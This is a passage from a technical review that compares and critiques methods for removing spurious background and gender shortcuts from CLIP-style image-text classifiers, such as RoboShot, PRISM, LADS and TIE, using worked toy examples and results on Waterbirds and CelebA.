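Here u_c is the embedding of the template filled with class c. The classifier uses the template with the highest score, on the theory that a prompt affected by a shortcut separates the classes less clearly.

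A shortcut can also increase the separation, as in the earlier toy example of a landbird over water. The cosines with "waterbird" and "landbird" were about 0.18 and −0.18, so the separation was 0.36 and the answer was wrong. A template that halved the water component of both class prompts would give the right answer with a separation of only 0.17, so the selection rule would select the template that gives the wrong answer.

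Across five encoders, the rule raised average worst-group accuracy from 36.7% to 44.9% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 80.6% on CelebA. A random template reached 40.1% on Waterbirds, so choosing by separation accounts for about 5 of the 8 points gained there. With ViT-L/14, accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 27.6% to 47.8%, but with ResNet-50 the rule reached 41.3%, which was lower than a random template (45.8%) or an average over all 80 templates (48.4%).

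*BiPrompt* (Gupta, Das and Sethi, 2026) adjusts both modalities for each test picture with a few gradient steps. On the image side, it splits the picture into foreground and background. The foreground alone should produce the same prediction as the whole picture, and the background alone should produce an unrelated one. The printed loss probably has a sign error, because it subtracts the cosine between the background's prediction and the whole picture's, so minimising it would make the two more alike. Correcting the sign would still leave a problem, because the cosine between two lists of class probabilities is zero only if no class has a nonzero probability in both. With two classes, the background would have to predict the opposite class with certainty, when ideally it should favour neither.

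On the text side, they move every class embedding toward the average of all classes:

f̂_c = αf_c + (1 − α)f̄

The second part adds the same amount to every class's dot product with the picture. When there are two classes and their embeddings have length 1, f̂₁ and f̂₂ also have equal lengths, so this step cannot change the predicted class for any positive α. Any benefit from the text side on Waterbirds must therefore come from the other weights the method adjusts.

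With a small CLIP model, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 40.0% to 66.6%. SEraser, an earlier method that adjusts for visual shortcuts only, reached 65.3%, so the new components added little. In this test, a segmentation model separated the birds from their backgrounds, so nobody had to name "water" as the spurious attribute. The method instead assumes that anything outside the object is spurious, and this assumption would not help with gender in a portrait. The method was less effective on BLIP-2, another image-text model, where worst-group accuracy rose from 28.2% to 35.5% and average accuracy fell slightly.

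### What each method requires

The table lists what a user must supply besides the class names or queries. It leaves out validation labels, which Yang and colleagues used to decide when to stop training and *FairerCLIP* used to choose its settings.

| Method | Attribute in words | Class labels | Attribute labels | Pictures | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated projection | Yes | No | No | None | None |
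| Berg and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Faces and captioned pictures | Two tokens |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only for the picture term | Task pictures | Projection layers |
| *FairerCLIP* | Yes | Optional | No | Task pictures | Two mappings |
| *SANER* | Yes, as word lists | No | No | Captioned pictures | Small network |
| Ye and colleagues | No | No | No | Test picture | None |
| Gupta and colleagues | No | No | No | Test picture | A few steps per picture |

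Lian and colleagues found no systematic fairness advantage for methods that use attribute labels or training. For image search, this conclusion depends heavily on their own method. On Flickr30K, gender skew was 0.129 for Berg and colleagues' tokens and 0.122 for *FairerCLIP*, both lower than the 0.143 for calibrated projection. Among methods that use neither labels nor training, only Lian and colleagues' new method had a lower skew than these two, at 0.118. A better formula may therefore replace training for a user who can supply only words, although the older formulas did not match the trained methods on this test.

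### Whether a person can read the learned tokens

The two tokens that Berg and colleagues train are vectors that need not match any word. Each starts as the embedding of padding, the filler that brings short texts to a fixed length. Starting from the embedding of a common word or from random numbers did not significantly change the final results. A person could look up the nearest word to each vector, but the training objective does not make that word describe what the token does.

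The tokens have no readable description, so a user cannot tell from them what they remove. Tokens trained on gender labels also reduced the racial skew on FairFace by about 40%. In a separate test, they cut the share of white people whom CLIP assigned to crime-related categories from 26.9% to 14.9%. These side effects are welcome, but only measurement revealed them and the failure on activities. A user also cannot edit the tokens to cover age instead of gender, and has to train new ones with new labels.

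*SANER* is easier to check because a user can read its word lists, notice a missing term and add it before retraining, although its network is no more readable than the tokens. The prompt pairs in calibration can be read and corrected in the same way. With both methods, the user still has to test the effect of the words they chose.

Readable prompts can be uninformative too. On Waterbirds with a small CLIP model, Ye and colleagues' method most often chose the template "a bright photo of a [class name]", followed by "a photo of a dirty [class name]". They suggest that "bright" is neutral with respect to the background and that "dirty" moves the prompt away from familiar associations, but they tested neither explanation. Neither phrase mentions water or land, so a user could not tell from the selected prompt which shortcut it had weakened.

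## Asking a language model which features are harmful or helpful

Calibration and *SANER* require a person to name an attribute, but someone with a new classification task may not know which one to name. In RoboShot, Adila and colleagues have a language model do this, so the user supplies only the class names. PRISM also starts from class names, but it has the language model write descriptions of whole scenes and learns a projection from them. Both methods assume that the associations a language model has learned from text resemble the ones an image-text model relies on.

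### From questions to directions

RoboShot asks the language model two questions. With ChatGPT, these were "List the biased/spurious differences between [classes]" and "List the true visual differences between [classes]". For Waterbirds, typical answers to the first are "water background" and "land background", and typical answers to the second are "short beak" and "long beak".

Each pair of answers gives one direction. If s₁ and s₂ are the two phrases and g is the text encoder, the direction is

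v = (g(s₁) − g(s₂)) / ‖g(s₁) − g(s₂)‖

Answers to the first question give harmful directions, and answers to the second give helpful ones. Within each set, RoboShot replaces the directions with perpendicular ones that span the same subspace. It then edits the image embedding x, first removing its component along each harmful direction v and then adding its component along each helpful direction u a second time:

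removal: x ← x − (x·v / v·v) v
boosting: x ← x + (x·u / u·u) u

After each removal, it rescales x to length 1. The classifier then compares the edited embedding with the ordinary class prompts. Removal is the familiar orthogonal projection, applied to the images instead of the prompts. Boosting is new and doubles the evidence that should decide the class.

Making the directions perpendicular matters most when there are many classes, because the language model then answers for every pair of classes and many of the helpful directions are nearly the same. Without this step, nearly the same component is doubled repeatedly, and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. Adila and colleagues tested this on PACS, which has seven kinds of object and four groups, one for each style, such as photographs or sketches. Skipping the step lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.3% to 33.0% for CLIP ViT-B/32 and from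 73.8% to 0.2% for ALIGN, an image-text model from Google. On Waterbirds, which has only two classes, skipping it raised worst-group accuracy for ViT-B/32 from 54.4% to 62.5%.

### Correcting the landbird over water

In the toy example, the picture is at (0.7, 0.3), where the first number measures water and the second measures landbird. The "waterbird" prompt is at (0.4, −0.6) and the "landbird" prompt is at (−0.4, 0.6). The classifier wrongly predicts "waterbird", which scores 0.10, while "landbird" scores −0.10.

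Suppose the language model's answers give a harmful direction of (0.9, 0.1) and a helpful one of (0.1, 0.9). Neither is pure, since each contains a little of the other axis. The picture's dot product with the harmful direction is 0.66, and the direction's squared length is 0.82. Removal therefore subtracts 0.66/0.82 ≈ 0.805 times the direction:

(0.7, 0.3) − 0.805 × (0.9, 0.1) ≈ (−0.0244, 0.2195)

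The scores are now −0.14 for "waterbird" and 0.14 for "landbird", so removal alone corrects the prediction. Boosting adds about 0.238 times the helpful direction:

(−0.0244, 0.2195) + 0.238 × (0.1, 0.9) ≈ (−0.0006, 0.4337)

This raises the landbird score to 0.26. (The calculation leaves out the rescaling, which doesn't affect the predicted class.)

The correction works here because the harmful direction is mostly water. If it were (0.6, 0.4), removal would leave about (0.077, −0.115), and the picture would again score 0.10 for "waterbird". For this picture, a harmful direction that leans toward "landbird" must contain more than 7/3 times as much water as landbird, or removing it destroys too much of the evidence for the right class.

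Removal also lowers the right-class scores of pictures that were already easy to classify. A landbird on land, at (−0.7, 0.3), scores 0.46 for the right class before removal and 0.24 after. Adila and colleagues found the same pattern in real embeddings, where removal moved pictures with unusual backgrounds toward the right answer and pictures with typical backgrounds toward the wrong one. Average accuracy falls when the second effect is larger.

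### What the theory guarantees

Two theorems describe how impure directions can be before the method stops working. Adila and colleagues model an embedding as a weighted sum of k perpendicular concepts, each of which is harmful, helpful or benign. Each direction from the language model has a fixed coefficient γ on the concept it is supposed to capture and normally distributed noise, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, on all the others. The benign parts of pictures and class prompts are random in the same way.

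The first theorem limits how much of a harmful concept s remains on average. As a share of its original coefficient, the remainder is at most

(k − 1)σ²/γₛ² + Σₜ σ²/γₜ²

where the sum runs over all the other harmful and helpful directions. Without noise, nothing remains. According to the second theorem, the average coefficient of a helpful concept grows by a factor of at least

1 + γ² / (γ² + (k − 1)σ²)

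which is 2 without noise.

Both guarantees weaken quickly as the number of concepts grows, because small amounts of noise on many concepts can add up to more than the signal on one. With γ = 1, σ = 0.1 and 501 concepts, the first term of the first bound is 5, so the theorem would allow the harmful coefficient to become five times as large. A tighter version in the appendix replaces this 5 with 5/6, which still allows up to 83% of the harmful concept to remain. The second theorem then guarantees a gain of only 17%. In a simulation by Adila and colleagues, the method tolerated noise of 10 to 20% of the signal, but it used only three concepts.

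The second theorem also assumes that a picture's harmful coefficients are zero or negative, although the water coefficient in the worked example is 0.7. The assumption seems to come from a mistaken index in the proof, which puts the harmful coefficient in a dropped term where the helpful one should be. Correcting the index makes the guaranteed gain slightly smaller, because removing a noisy harmful direction also removes a little of the helpful concept.

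A more serious limitation is that the theorems assume the noise has mean zero. If "land background" always leans toward "landbird" because both contain "land", the error is systematic, and adding more phrases of the same kind will not cancel it. The theorems also don't cover cases where the language model labels a useful feature as spurious.

Averaging the embeddings of related concepts cancels some of the noise in practice. Adila and colleagues first removed only the "land" and "water" directions from the embeddings of the Waterbirds pictures, which raised worst-group accuracy from 29.6% to 31.5%. They then asked a language model for an exhaustive list of concepts related to each word and used the average embedding of each list instead. Worst-group accuracy rose to 55.1%, although average accuracy fell from 87.1% to 78.8%.

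The assumption that embeddings are sums of concepts also has some support. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds and compared each composite's embedding with the sum of its two parts' embeddings. Over 300,000 composites, the average cosine similarity was 0.82 for a mid-sized CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, compared with 0.66 for DINOv2, which learned from images alone. These scores are somewhat inflated because image embeddings have a lot in common whatever the images show. If every pair among the three embeddings had a cosine of 0.5, the score would be 0.58. The test also doesn't show that the concepts are perpendicular.

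### Gains and failures

The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, with ChatGPT as the language model. AltCLIP is a version of CLIP with a different text encoder.

| Encoder and test set | Unmodified | Removal only | Boosting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, Waterbirds | 27.9 | 50.4 | 30.2 | 54.4 |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 27.3 | 35.8 | 29.8 | 45.2 |
| ALIGN, Waterbirds | 50.3 | 41.6 | 56.4 | 41.0 |
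| AltCLIP, Waterbirds | 35.8 | 59.0 | 35.2 | 54.8 |
| ViT-B/32, CelebA | 72.7 | 81.5 | 71.3 | 80.5 |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 74.3 | 82.8 | 73.1 | 82.6 |
| ALIGN, CelebA | 77.2 | 78.0 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| AltCLIP, CelebA | 79.7 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 77.2 |

The full method improved on the unmodified model in six of these eight cases, but it was the best of the four options in only three. For the two CLIP models, most of the gain came from removal. On CelebA, boosting alone lowered worst-group accuracy for both CLIP models, and adding it to removal did not help, although Adila and colleagues describe boosting as effective on that dataset because language models can easily describe its visual features. A user without labelled pictures could not tell which steps to keep.

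The clearest failure is ALIGN on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy fell by 9 points and average accuracy fell from 72.0% to 50.9%. When Adila and colleagues plotted the harmful and helpful directions, the two were indistinguishable in ALIGN's text embeddings. Removing the harmful directions therefore also removes much of the helpful ones. This fits the ablation, in which boosting alone raised worst-group accuracy to 56.4%.

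Average accuracy on Waterbirds sometimes fell even when worst-group accuracy improved, from 88.7% to 79.9% for ViT-L/14 and from 90.1% to 78.5% for AltCLIP. The abstract mentions only a trivial decrease over all datasets. It also reports an average improvement of 15.98% in worst-group accuracy. This cannot be a plain average in percentage points, because the mean gain over the 25 combinations of model and dataset in the main results, including text classification, is 6.4 points.

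As a simpler baseline, Adila and colleagues used the same knowledge by writing the background into the class prompts, as in "waterbird with land background". This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 43.5% for ViT-B/32 but lowered it for the other three encoders, including ViT-L/14 (to 10.4%) and ALIGN (to 5.8%). Mentioning the attribute in a prompt evidently does not make the classifier ignore it.

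Ye and colleagues reran RoboShot as a baseline for their own method, with mixed results. On Waterbirds, their ViT-B/32 started with nearly the same worst-group accuracy as in the original paper (27.5%) but rose only to 39.3%, 15 points below the original result. ViT-L/14 reached 48.1%, slightly better than in the original. ALIGN again got worse, falling from 50.0% to 38.3%, and a ResNet-50 that Adila and colleagues had not tested fell from 41.0% to 27.6%. Over five encoders, mean worst-group accuracy rose from 36.7% to 41.5%, while average accuracy fell from 84.1% to 71.4%. On CelebA, both measures rose by 3 to 4 points.

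### How much depends on the language model

Adila and colleagues repeated the tests with three weaker language models. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for ViT-B/32. VLCS contains photos of five kinds of object from four collections, and each collection is a group.

| Test set | Unmodified | ChatGPT | Flan-T5 | GPT-2 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 27.9 | 54.4 | 32.4 | 39.9 | 36.5 |
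| CelebA | 72.7 | 80.5 | 68.2 | 74.1 | 82.0 |
| PACS | 82.1 | 86.3 | 80.3 | 74.0 | 71.9 |
| VLCS | 20.5 | 33.0 | 20.5 | 26.1 | 18.2 |

The RoboShot paper concludes that its method still beats the unmodified model when the language model is weak, but this is true on Waterbirds and not on PACS. On PACS, all three weaker language models lowered worst-group accuracy, by 2 to 10 points. Over all four test sets, the weaker models improved the result in six of twelve cases, worsened it in five and left it unchanged in one.

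The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language model's strength, because the prompts also differed. Flan-T5 and GPT-2 were given fragments to complete, such as "[class] typically", and LLaMA was prompted to list characteristics of one class at a time. Only ChatGPT was prompted to compare the classes, which best suits a method built on differences.

Asking a language model for spurious differences between classes can also miss the attribute that separates the groups. In PACS, the groups differ in style, and a list of spurious differences between dogs and elephants is unlikely to mention sketches. For ViT-L/14, removal left worst-group accuracy on PACS unchanged at 79.8%, while boosting raised it to 83.8%. The gain seems to come from better descriptions of the objects, not from identifying the difference in style.

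### PRISM: learning a projection from generated scenes

In PRISM, Molahasani and colleagues use the language model more extensively. They first prompt it for attributes that might bias a classifier with the given class names, then for scene descriptions with one placeholder for the class and one for the attribute. Filling in every combination produces sentences about landbirds on land and also about landbirds on water, even if the latter are rare in ordinary text. PRISM-mini, which uses plain projection, needs only the list of attributes.

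The full method learns a matrix P from the scenes, using a loss with two parts. One part compares sentences with the same class and different attributes, and the other compares sentences with the same attribute and different classes. For two projected sentence embeddings t and t′, the contributions are

same class, different attribute: 1 − cos(t, t′)
different class, same attribute: max(0, cos(t, t′) − m)

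The first part has the same aim as calibration. The second pushes the classes apart until their similarity falls to the margin m. A margin of 0.6 gave the best worst-group accuracy on both datasets.

A small example shows the effect of the second part. Suppose the embeddings have three axes, one for what all the sentences share, one for the bird and one for the background, with coordinates (0.8, ±0.3, ±0.5). Two sentences about the same bird on different backgrounds have a cosine of 0.49. Two about different birds on the same background have a cosine of 0.82, so the background affects similarity more than the bird does. Deleting the background axis raises the first cosine to 1 but lowers the second only to 0.75, which is above the margin. If P also shrinks the shared axis to three quarters of its length, the second cosine falls to 0.6 and the loss is zero. PRISM can therefore reduce more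 than the named attribute, whereas PRISM-mini removes only the span of the attribute prompts.

The table gives worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second, in per cent.

| Encoder and test set | Unmodified | PRISM-mini | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 36.4 / 89.3 | 69.5 / 92.6 | 84.2 / 93.6 |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 72.8 / 87.6 | 82.6 / 84.4 | 84.0 / 86.9 |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 38.3 / 92.8 | 62.0 / 91.7 | 70.2 / 91.9 |
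| ResNet-50, CelebA | 75.8 / 82.4 | 70.3 / 79.2 | 83.3 / 89.0 |

PRISM improved worst-group accuracy in all four cases with almost no loss of average accuracy. Its 48-point gain for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds is far larger than the original gains from projection, calibration or RoboShot with that encoder. With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, calibration had a higher worst-group accuracy (74.0%) than PRISM but a much lower average (78.7%). Molahasani and colleagues suggest that the weaker encoder entangles birds and backgrounds more, which makes the shortcut harder to find without prepared prompts.

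PRISM's comparison with RoboShot is less informative. The PRISM paper lists RoboShot's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 45.2%, a gain of 8.8 points over PRISM's baseline of 36.4%. The RoboShot paper reports the same 45.2%, but its baseline was 27.3%, so the gain was 17.9 points. PRISM would still be well ahead, but the difference between the gains is smaller than it appears in the table.

PRISM trains without images, but its settings affect the result. Molahasani and colleagues varied the margin and the number of scene descriptions, and found that too few or too many descriptions lowered worst-group accuracy. They also used a learning rate of 0.1 for Waterbirds and 0.01 for CelebA. Someone with only class names could not check these choices.

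The choice of language model matters even more. The next table shows PRISM on CelebA with ViT-L/14, again in per cent.

| Language model | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified CLIP) | 72.8 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 58.9 | 90.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion parameters | 68.3 | 89.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.6 | 86.6 |
| o1 | 77.9 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 86.9 |

With Llama and the small DeepSeek model, worst-group accuracy was 14 and 4.5 points lower, respectively, than with no correction. OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, did worse than the much smaller GPT-4o mini, which conflicts with Molahasani and colleagues' conclusion that more capable language models give better results. The main CelebA result matches the figure for GPT-4o, the best of the five models. If the worst group is the 180 blond men, GPT-4o's lead is only about four pictures over GPT-4o mini, but about 45 over Llama.

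Choosing a different encoder may help as much as using RoboShot or PRISM. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 image-text models without any correction. Those trained on DFN-5B, a large filtered collection, averaged a worst-group accuracy of 86.2% on CelebA, higher than the best results of RoboShot (83.4%) and PRISM (84.0%) on older encoders. The study's prompts also listed several hair shades for each class, such as "platinum blonde" and "auburn", so the training data may not explain the whole difference.

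### Do text and pictures share their associations?

Molahasani and colleagues argue for asking a language model because it learns the same kinds of coincidence that CLIP could have learned from captions and pictures. A language model is trained to predict the next word, so if "camel" often occurs near "desert" in its training text, it gives "desert" a high probability after "camel", whether the link is causal or coincidental.

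The language model's training text, CLIP's training captions and the pictures paired with those captions can differ from one another. People rarely mention what is obvious in a picture, so a background can be common in pictures and rare in text. Mertia and colleagues add that language models miss associations created by how a dataset was built, such as the pasted objects in UrbanCars, where both methods did worse than a classifier trained on uncorrected embeddings. Waterbirds may also be too easy a test of whether a language model can name spurious features, because it is a standard example in papers about shortcuts and the model could have learned the answer from them.

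To test part of the premise, Molahasani and colleagues generated descriptions of bird species in various places and had CLIP classify the descriptions as if they were pictures. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The paper defines its group labels with the background first and the class second. That order would mean that CLIP recognises waterbirds in pictures more often on land (87.6%) than on water (59.8%), so the table assumes the reverse order.

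| Input | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 99.0 | 87.6 | 38.3 | 59.8 |
| Descriptions | 100 | 33.1 | 41.9 | 96.8 |

An unusual background lowers accuracy on both descriptions and pictures, as expected from the premise, but the effect is much larger for descriptions. Accuracy on descriptions falls by 67 points for landbirds and 55 for waterbirds, compared with 11 and 21 points on pictures. The group with the lowest accuracy is landbirds on water for descriptions and waterbirds on land for pictures. CLIP misclassifies 40% of the waterbird pictures even when the background is water, so much of the error in the worst group for pictures must have another cause.

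The larger effect in text is unsurprising, since much of a short sentence such as "a duck in a forest" describes the place. As with the cosines between prompts, text shows the direction of an association but not its strength in pictures. Because the test compares CLIP's text encoder with its image encoder, it supports computing a correction from sentences but does not show that a language model will name the right attribute.

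Checking the language model's proposals against images would address this directly. *SEM* (Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier audits of image generators that combined language models with visual question answering to look for proposed biases in the generated images. RoboShot and PRISM have no such step, so whatever the language model lists goes straight into the correction.

### Describing the class instead of the shortcut

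In one version of their method, Guimard and colleagues ask a language model only to paraphrase the class prompt, not to say which features are harmful. A sparse autoencoder breaks the text embeddings into many features, and the method gives each feature j a relevance score S(j), the share of a varied set of neutral captions for which the feature is less active than it typically is for the paraphrases. The method multiplies the feature's activation by S(j)², which shrinks it if the feature is no more active than it usually is for neutral captions, and fills the gap with the feature's typical value for those captions.

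The language model no longer guesses the shortcut, so a wrong guess cannot do harm. However, the score measures only whether a feature is unusually active for the class, not whether it defines the class. If the embedding of "waterbird" contains a strong water feature, that feature will be far more active for the paraphrases than for most neutral captions, so it will score close to 1 and remain in the embedding. The method therefore works best on features incidental to the prompt and worst on strong associations between the class name and its usual background.

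Two other versions handle this case by adding prompts that name the attribute, such as "a photo of a man" for gender. They score each feature on whether it is active for one attribute value and not for the others, then reduce it according to how far this score exceeds its relevance to the class. A water feature would have both a high attribute score and high relevance to the class, so the method might reduce it only slightly even when the prompts name the attribute.

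## Moving image embeddings along a direction given in words

Methods can also use a text-defined direction to move an image embedding, for example from "on water" toward "in the forest", instead of deleting part of it. Some methods move the embedding of each image they classify, while others move embeddings only to create extra training data.

In the toy example, the misclassified landbird over water is at (0.7, 0.3) on the water and landbird axes. Projection sets every picture's water coordinate to zero, which moves this one to (0, 0.3). Translation adds a fixed vector to chosen pictures. If pictures with water have an average water coordinate of 0.6, subtracting (0.6, 0) from each of them moves the landbird to (0.1, 0.3) and changes a water coordinate of 0.5 to −0.1. Their average water coordinate becomes zero, but the differences between them remain. Either operation corrects the prediction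 for this landbird.

Augmentation adds shifted copies of image embeddings to the training set and leaves the test images unchanged. Suppose all training landbirds are on land, at (−0.7, 0.3), and all training waterbirds are on water, at (0.7, −0.3). A classifier can separate them by either coordinate. After we add a landbird at (0.7, 0.3) and a waterbird at (−0.7, −0.3), only the second coordinate reliably separates the two classes.

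### LADS: shifted copies for training

*Using Language to Extend to Unseen Domains* (Dunlap, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) introduces LADS, which creates such copies from descriptions. LADS is for users who have labelled pictures from one domain, such as photographs, but no pictures from another domain they expect to encounter, such as paintings. The user describes both domains, for example as "a photo of a [class name]" and "a painting of a [class name]".

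A small network f, with one hidden layer, turns each image embedding x into a shifted one, f(x). Its domain-alignment loss compares the picture's shift with the shift between the two descriptions:

L_DA = Σᵢ [1 − cos(f(xᵢ) − xᵢ, t(new, yᵢ) − t(old, yᵢ))]

Here t(new, yᵢ) is the embedding of the prompt that combines the new domain with the picture's class yᵢ. The loss is zero when both shifts point the same way, whatever their lengths. This assumes that a change of domain has the same direction in pictures as in text. The class-consistency loss is

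L_CC = −Σᵢ log [ exp(f(xᵢ)·t(yᵢ)) / Σ_c exp(f(xᵢ)·t(c)) ]

The class-consistency loss L_CC is low when CLIP's ordinary class prompts still assign the shifted embedding to the right class. Training minimises αL_DA + (1 − α)L_CC, where L_DA is the domain-alignment loss, and uses a separate network f for each new domain. A linear classifier then trains on both the original and shifted embeddings. At test time the classifier receives unshifted embeddings, so f is no longer needed.

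For spurious backgrounds, CLIP first predicts whether each training picture shows land or water, and f learns to shift the picture's embedding toward the other background. The user doesn't have to label the backgrounds but must already suspect that they are spurious.

Dunlap and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which every training landbird is in a forest and every training waterbird is on water. With ViT-L/14, a linear classifier trained on the original embeddings got 97.8% of the test pictures with matching backgrounds right, but 62.3% of those with mismatched backgrounds. LADS raised accuracy on mismatched backgrounds to 71.8% and kept accuracy on matching ones at 98.1%. Both losses were necessary, since either one alone gave about 59% on mismatched backgrounds. However, zero-shot CLIP also gets roughly 71.8% of the mismatched pictures right, so LADS recovered the robustness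 lost in training while keeping the benefit of training on pictures with matching backgrounds. The 71.8% is an average over mismatched pictures, not a worst-group accuracy.

The paper reports that accuracy on unseen domains almost doubled on its tests of bias. That is consistent with its results on Colored MNIST, but cannot be true of Waterbirds. The task in Colored MNIST is to recognise handwritten digits. Even digits are red and odd digits are blue in the training set, while colours are random in the test set. Average accuracy across test pictures that match the training colours and those that don't rose from 69.5% to 87.9%.

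Gains were smaller when the domain was an artistic style. When trained on photographs of 200 bird species, the plain classifier was 64.3% accurate on paintings of the same species, and the classifier with LADS was 66.2% accurate.

LADS failed where CLIP could not recognise the domain. When trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographed house numbers, it scored 52.0%, while zero-shot CLIP with prompts for both domains scored 57.3%. CLIP could tell which of the two collections a digit came from only about 20% of the time. LADS also did worse than zero-shot CLIP on OfficeHome, a collection of everyday objects in four styles. After training on clip art, it scored 88.0% on unseen styles, compared with 91.3% for zero-shot CLIP. Dunlap and colleagues traced this to 37 of the 65 classes, for which zero-shot CLIP already classified clip art better than a trained classifier did. On the other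 28, LADS scored 92.3% and zero-shot CLIP 91.4%. They advise against using LADS when training does not beat zero-shot CLIP on most classes of the training domain.

### How much the description contributes

Dunlap and colleagues also tested LADS with wrong descriptions. With "at disco" and "at Supreme Court" in place of the forest and water descriptions, accuracy on mismatched Waterbirds pictures was 67.8%, which preserved more than half of the original gain. A pair of meaningless phrases gave 56.2%, which is worse than no augmentation. Some of the benefit may come from adding varied training data rather than from naming the right background. The evidence is weak, though, because the plain classifier's result had a standard deviation of almost 4 points over five runs.

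*LARE* (Sakurai, Ishii and colleagues, 2024) drops the description of the new domain, so the user supplies only class names. Its network turns each image embedding into a box in the joint space, defined by two opposite corners. One loss pushes the corners apart, and three others keep both corners and the centre close to the correct class prompt. The classifier then trains on the original embeddings and on random points from the boxes, using five points per image for the bird photographs.

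The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that Sakurai and colleagues measured on unseen styles. CoCa is an image-text model that also learns to write captions. In DomainNet, the classifier trains on sketches and has to recognise clip art, paintings and photographs.

| Method | Bird paintings, CLIP | Bird paintings, CoCa | DomainNet, CLIP | DomainNet, CoCa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 55.1 | 64.8 | 96.1 | 96.5 |
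| Plain classifier | 65.3 | 72.0 | 92.7 | 93.6 |
| LADS | 66.2 | 72.6 | 94.9 | 95.2 |
| LARE | 66.0 | 73.3 | 95.0 | 96.1 |

Random points near the class did about as well as a shift toward "painting", so for changes of style, naming the new domain adds little beyond keeping the class intact. Sakurai and colleagues did not test spurious backgrounds, where the name should matter more. If the box of random points around the embedding of a landbird in a forest does not extend as far as water backgrounds, the background still predicts the class as well as before.

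### TIE: translation at test time

TIE requires no training. Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, take one prompt for each attribute value a, such as "a photo with a water background", and rescale its embedding to length 1 to get a direction vₐ. The step size λₐ is the average dot product of vₐ with the embeddings of pictures that have this attribute value. TIE then moves each such picture by

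x ← x − λₐvₐ

and compares the result with the ordinary class prompts. Pictures with water move along one direction and pictures with land along another.

The effect on the classifier is simple. For a class prompt w, the new score is

(x − λₐvₐ)·w = x·w − λₐ(vₐ·w)

The last term is the same for every picture with the same background. With two classes, TIE is therefore equivalent to using one decision threshold for pictures with water and another for pictures with land. In the toy example, it raises the landbird score of every water picture by 0.48 relative to the waterbird score. If a waterbird and a landbird have the same background and CLIP scores the waterbird as more like a landbird, TIE cannot correct their order. Because vₐ is the embedding of a whole prompt and not a difference between two prompts, part of the shift comes from wording that both background prompts share, which can favour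 one class on every background.

TIE requires a background label for each test picture. A variant called TIE* uses CLIP to predict the label by choosing the attribute prompt closest to the picture. A wrong label can make classification worse. In the toy space, a waterbird on land at (−0.6, −0.3) should move to (0, −0.3), where the classifier labels it correctly. If CLIP labels the background as water, the picture moves to (−1.2, −0.3), where the classifier scores it even more strongly as a landbird.

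Lu and colleagues argue that an impure direction harms translation less than projection. In their model, an image has an attribute coordinate and a class coordinate, each with a mean of +1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The attribute direction is (1, α), where α is the amount of class information it contains by mistake, and the class prompt is (1, β). They conclude that projection, as in RoboShot, is better only when α is close to zero.

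Their formula for projection contains an error. At α = 0, it gives an accuracy that rises with β. But projection has then deleted the attribute coordinate, so β only scales the one remaining coordinate, which cannot change a prediction. Recalculating the model with β = 1 gives these worst-group accuracies, in per cent. Without any correction, worst-group accuracy is 50%.

| α | Projection | Translation |
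|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 76.0 |
| 0.2 | 78.4 | 72.5 |
| 0.4 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| 0.6 | 63.4 | 72.0 |

Impurity in the direction harms translation less than projection, but projection still performs better until α reaches about 0.4. Projection subtracts each image's own component along the direction, including any evidence about the image's class. Translation subtracts an average over both classes, in which this evidence cancels out if the classes are balanced. When the direction is pure, projection performs better because it also removes variation in the background between images.

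In practice, the direction seems impure enough that translation works better. Lu and colleagues tried 36 combinations of land and water prompts on Waterbirds, and TIE clearly outperformed RoboShot. Wording still matters for TIE*, which also uses the prompts to predict the background. With ViT-L/14, its worst-group accuracy was 54.0% for the general terms "fluid" and "ground", 61.6% for "water" and "land", and 65.3% for an average over specific terms such as "lake" and "farmland".

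### Density-Aware Translation

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues object that a global shift needs a step size fitted to each dataset and ignores how unevenly CLIP's embeddings are spread. Common kinds of picture lie close to the average embedding, while rare ones, such as waterbirds on land, lie in sparser regions, yet the shift moves them all by the same vector. Their Density-Aware Translation (DAT) rescales similarity scores according to how typical a picture is of each group and, despite its name, leaves the embeddings in place.

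DAT starts with a small reference set of pictures for each group, such as 56 landbirds on water. For a test picture z, it finds the k nearest reference pictures in each group and computes

D(z) = (1/k) Σₒ dₖ(z) / dₖ(o)

where o runs over these neighbours and dₖ is the distance to the k-th nearest reference picture. A value near 1 means that z fits in with the group, and a larger value means that it is an outlier. DAT then divides the picture's similarity s to the group prompt, such as "a photo of a landbird in water", by a power of this value:

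s′ = s / (D(z) + ε)^λ

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. For each class, DAT also averages the rescaled group scores with the similarity to the plain class prompt. DAT then predicts the class with the highest score, whether that is a rescaled group score or an average.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues set λ = 10 for Waterbirds, which gives the reference pictures far more influence than the text. If D is 1.1 for one group and 1.0 for another, the first group's score shrinks by a factor of about 2.6, and the prompts' contributions would have to differ by the same factor to compensate. With this setting, DAT works much like a classifier that assigns the test picture to the group of labelled pictures it most resembles.

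### Results for TIE and DAT

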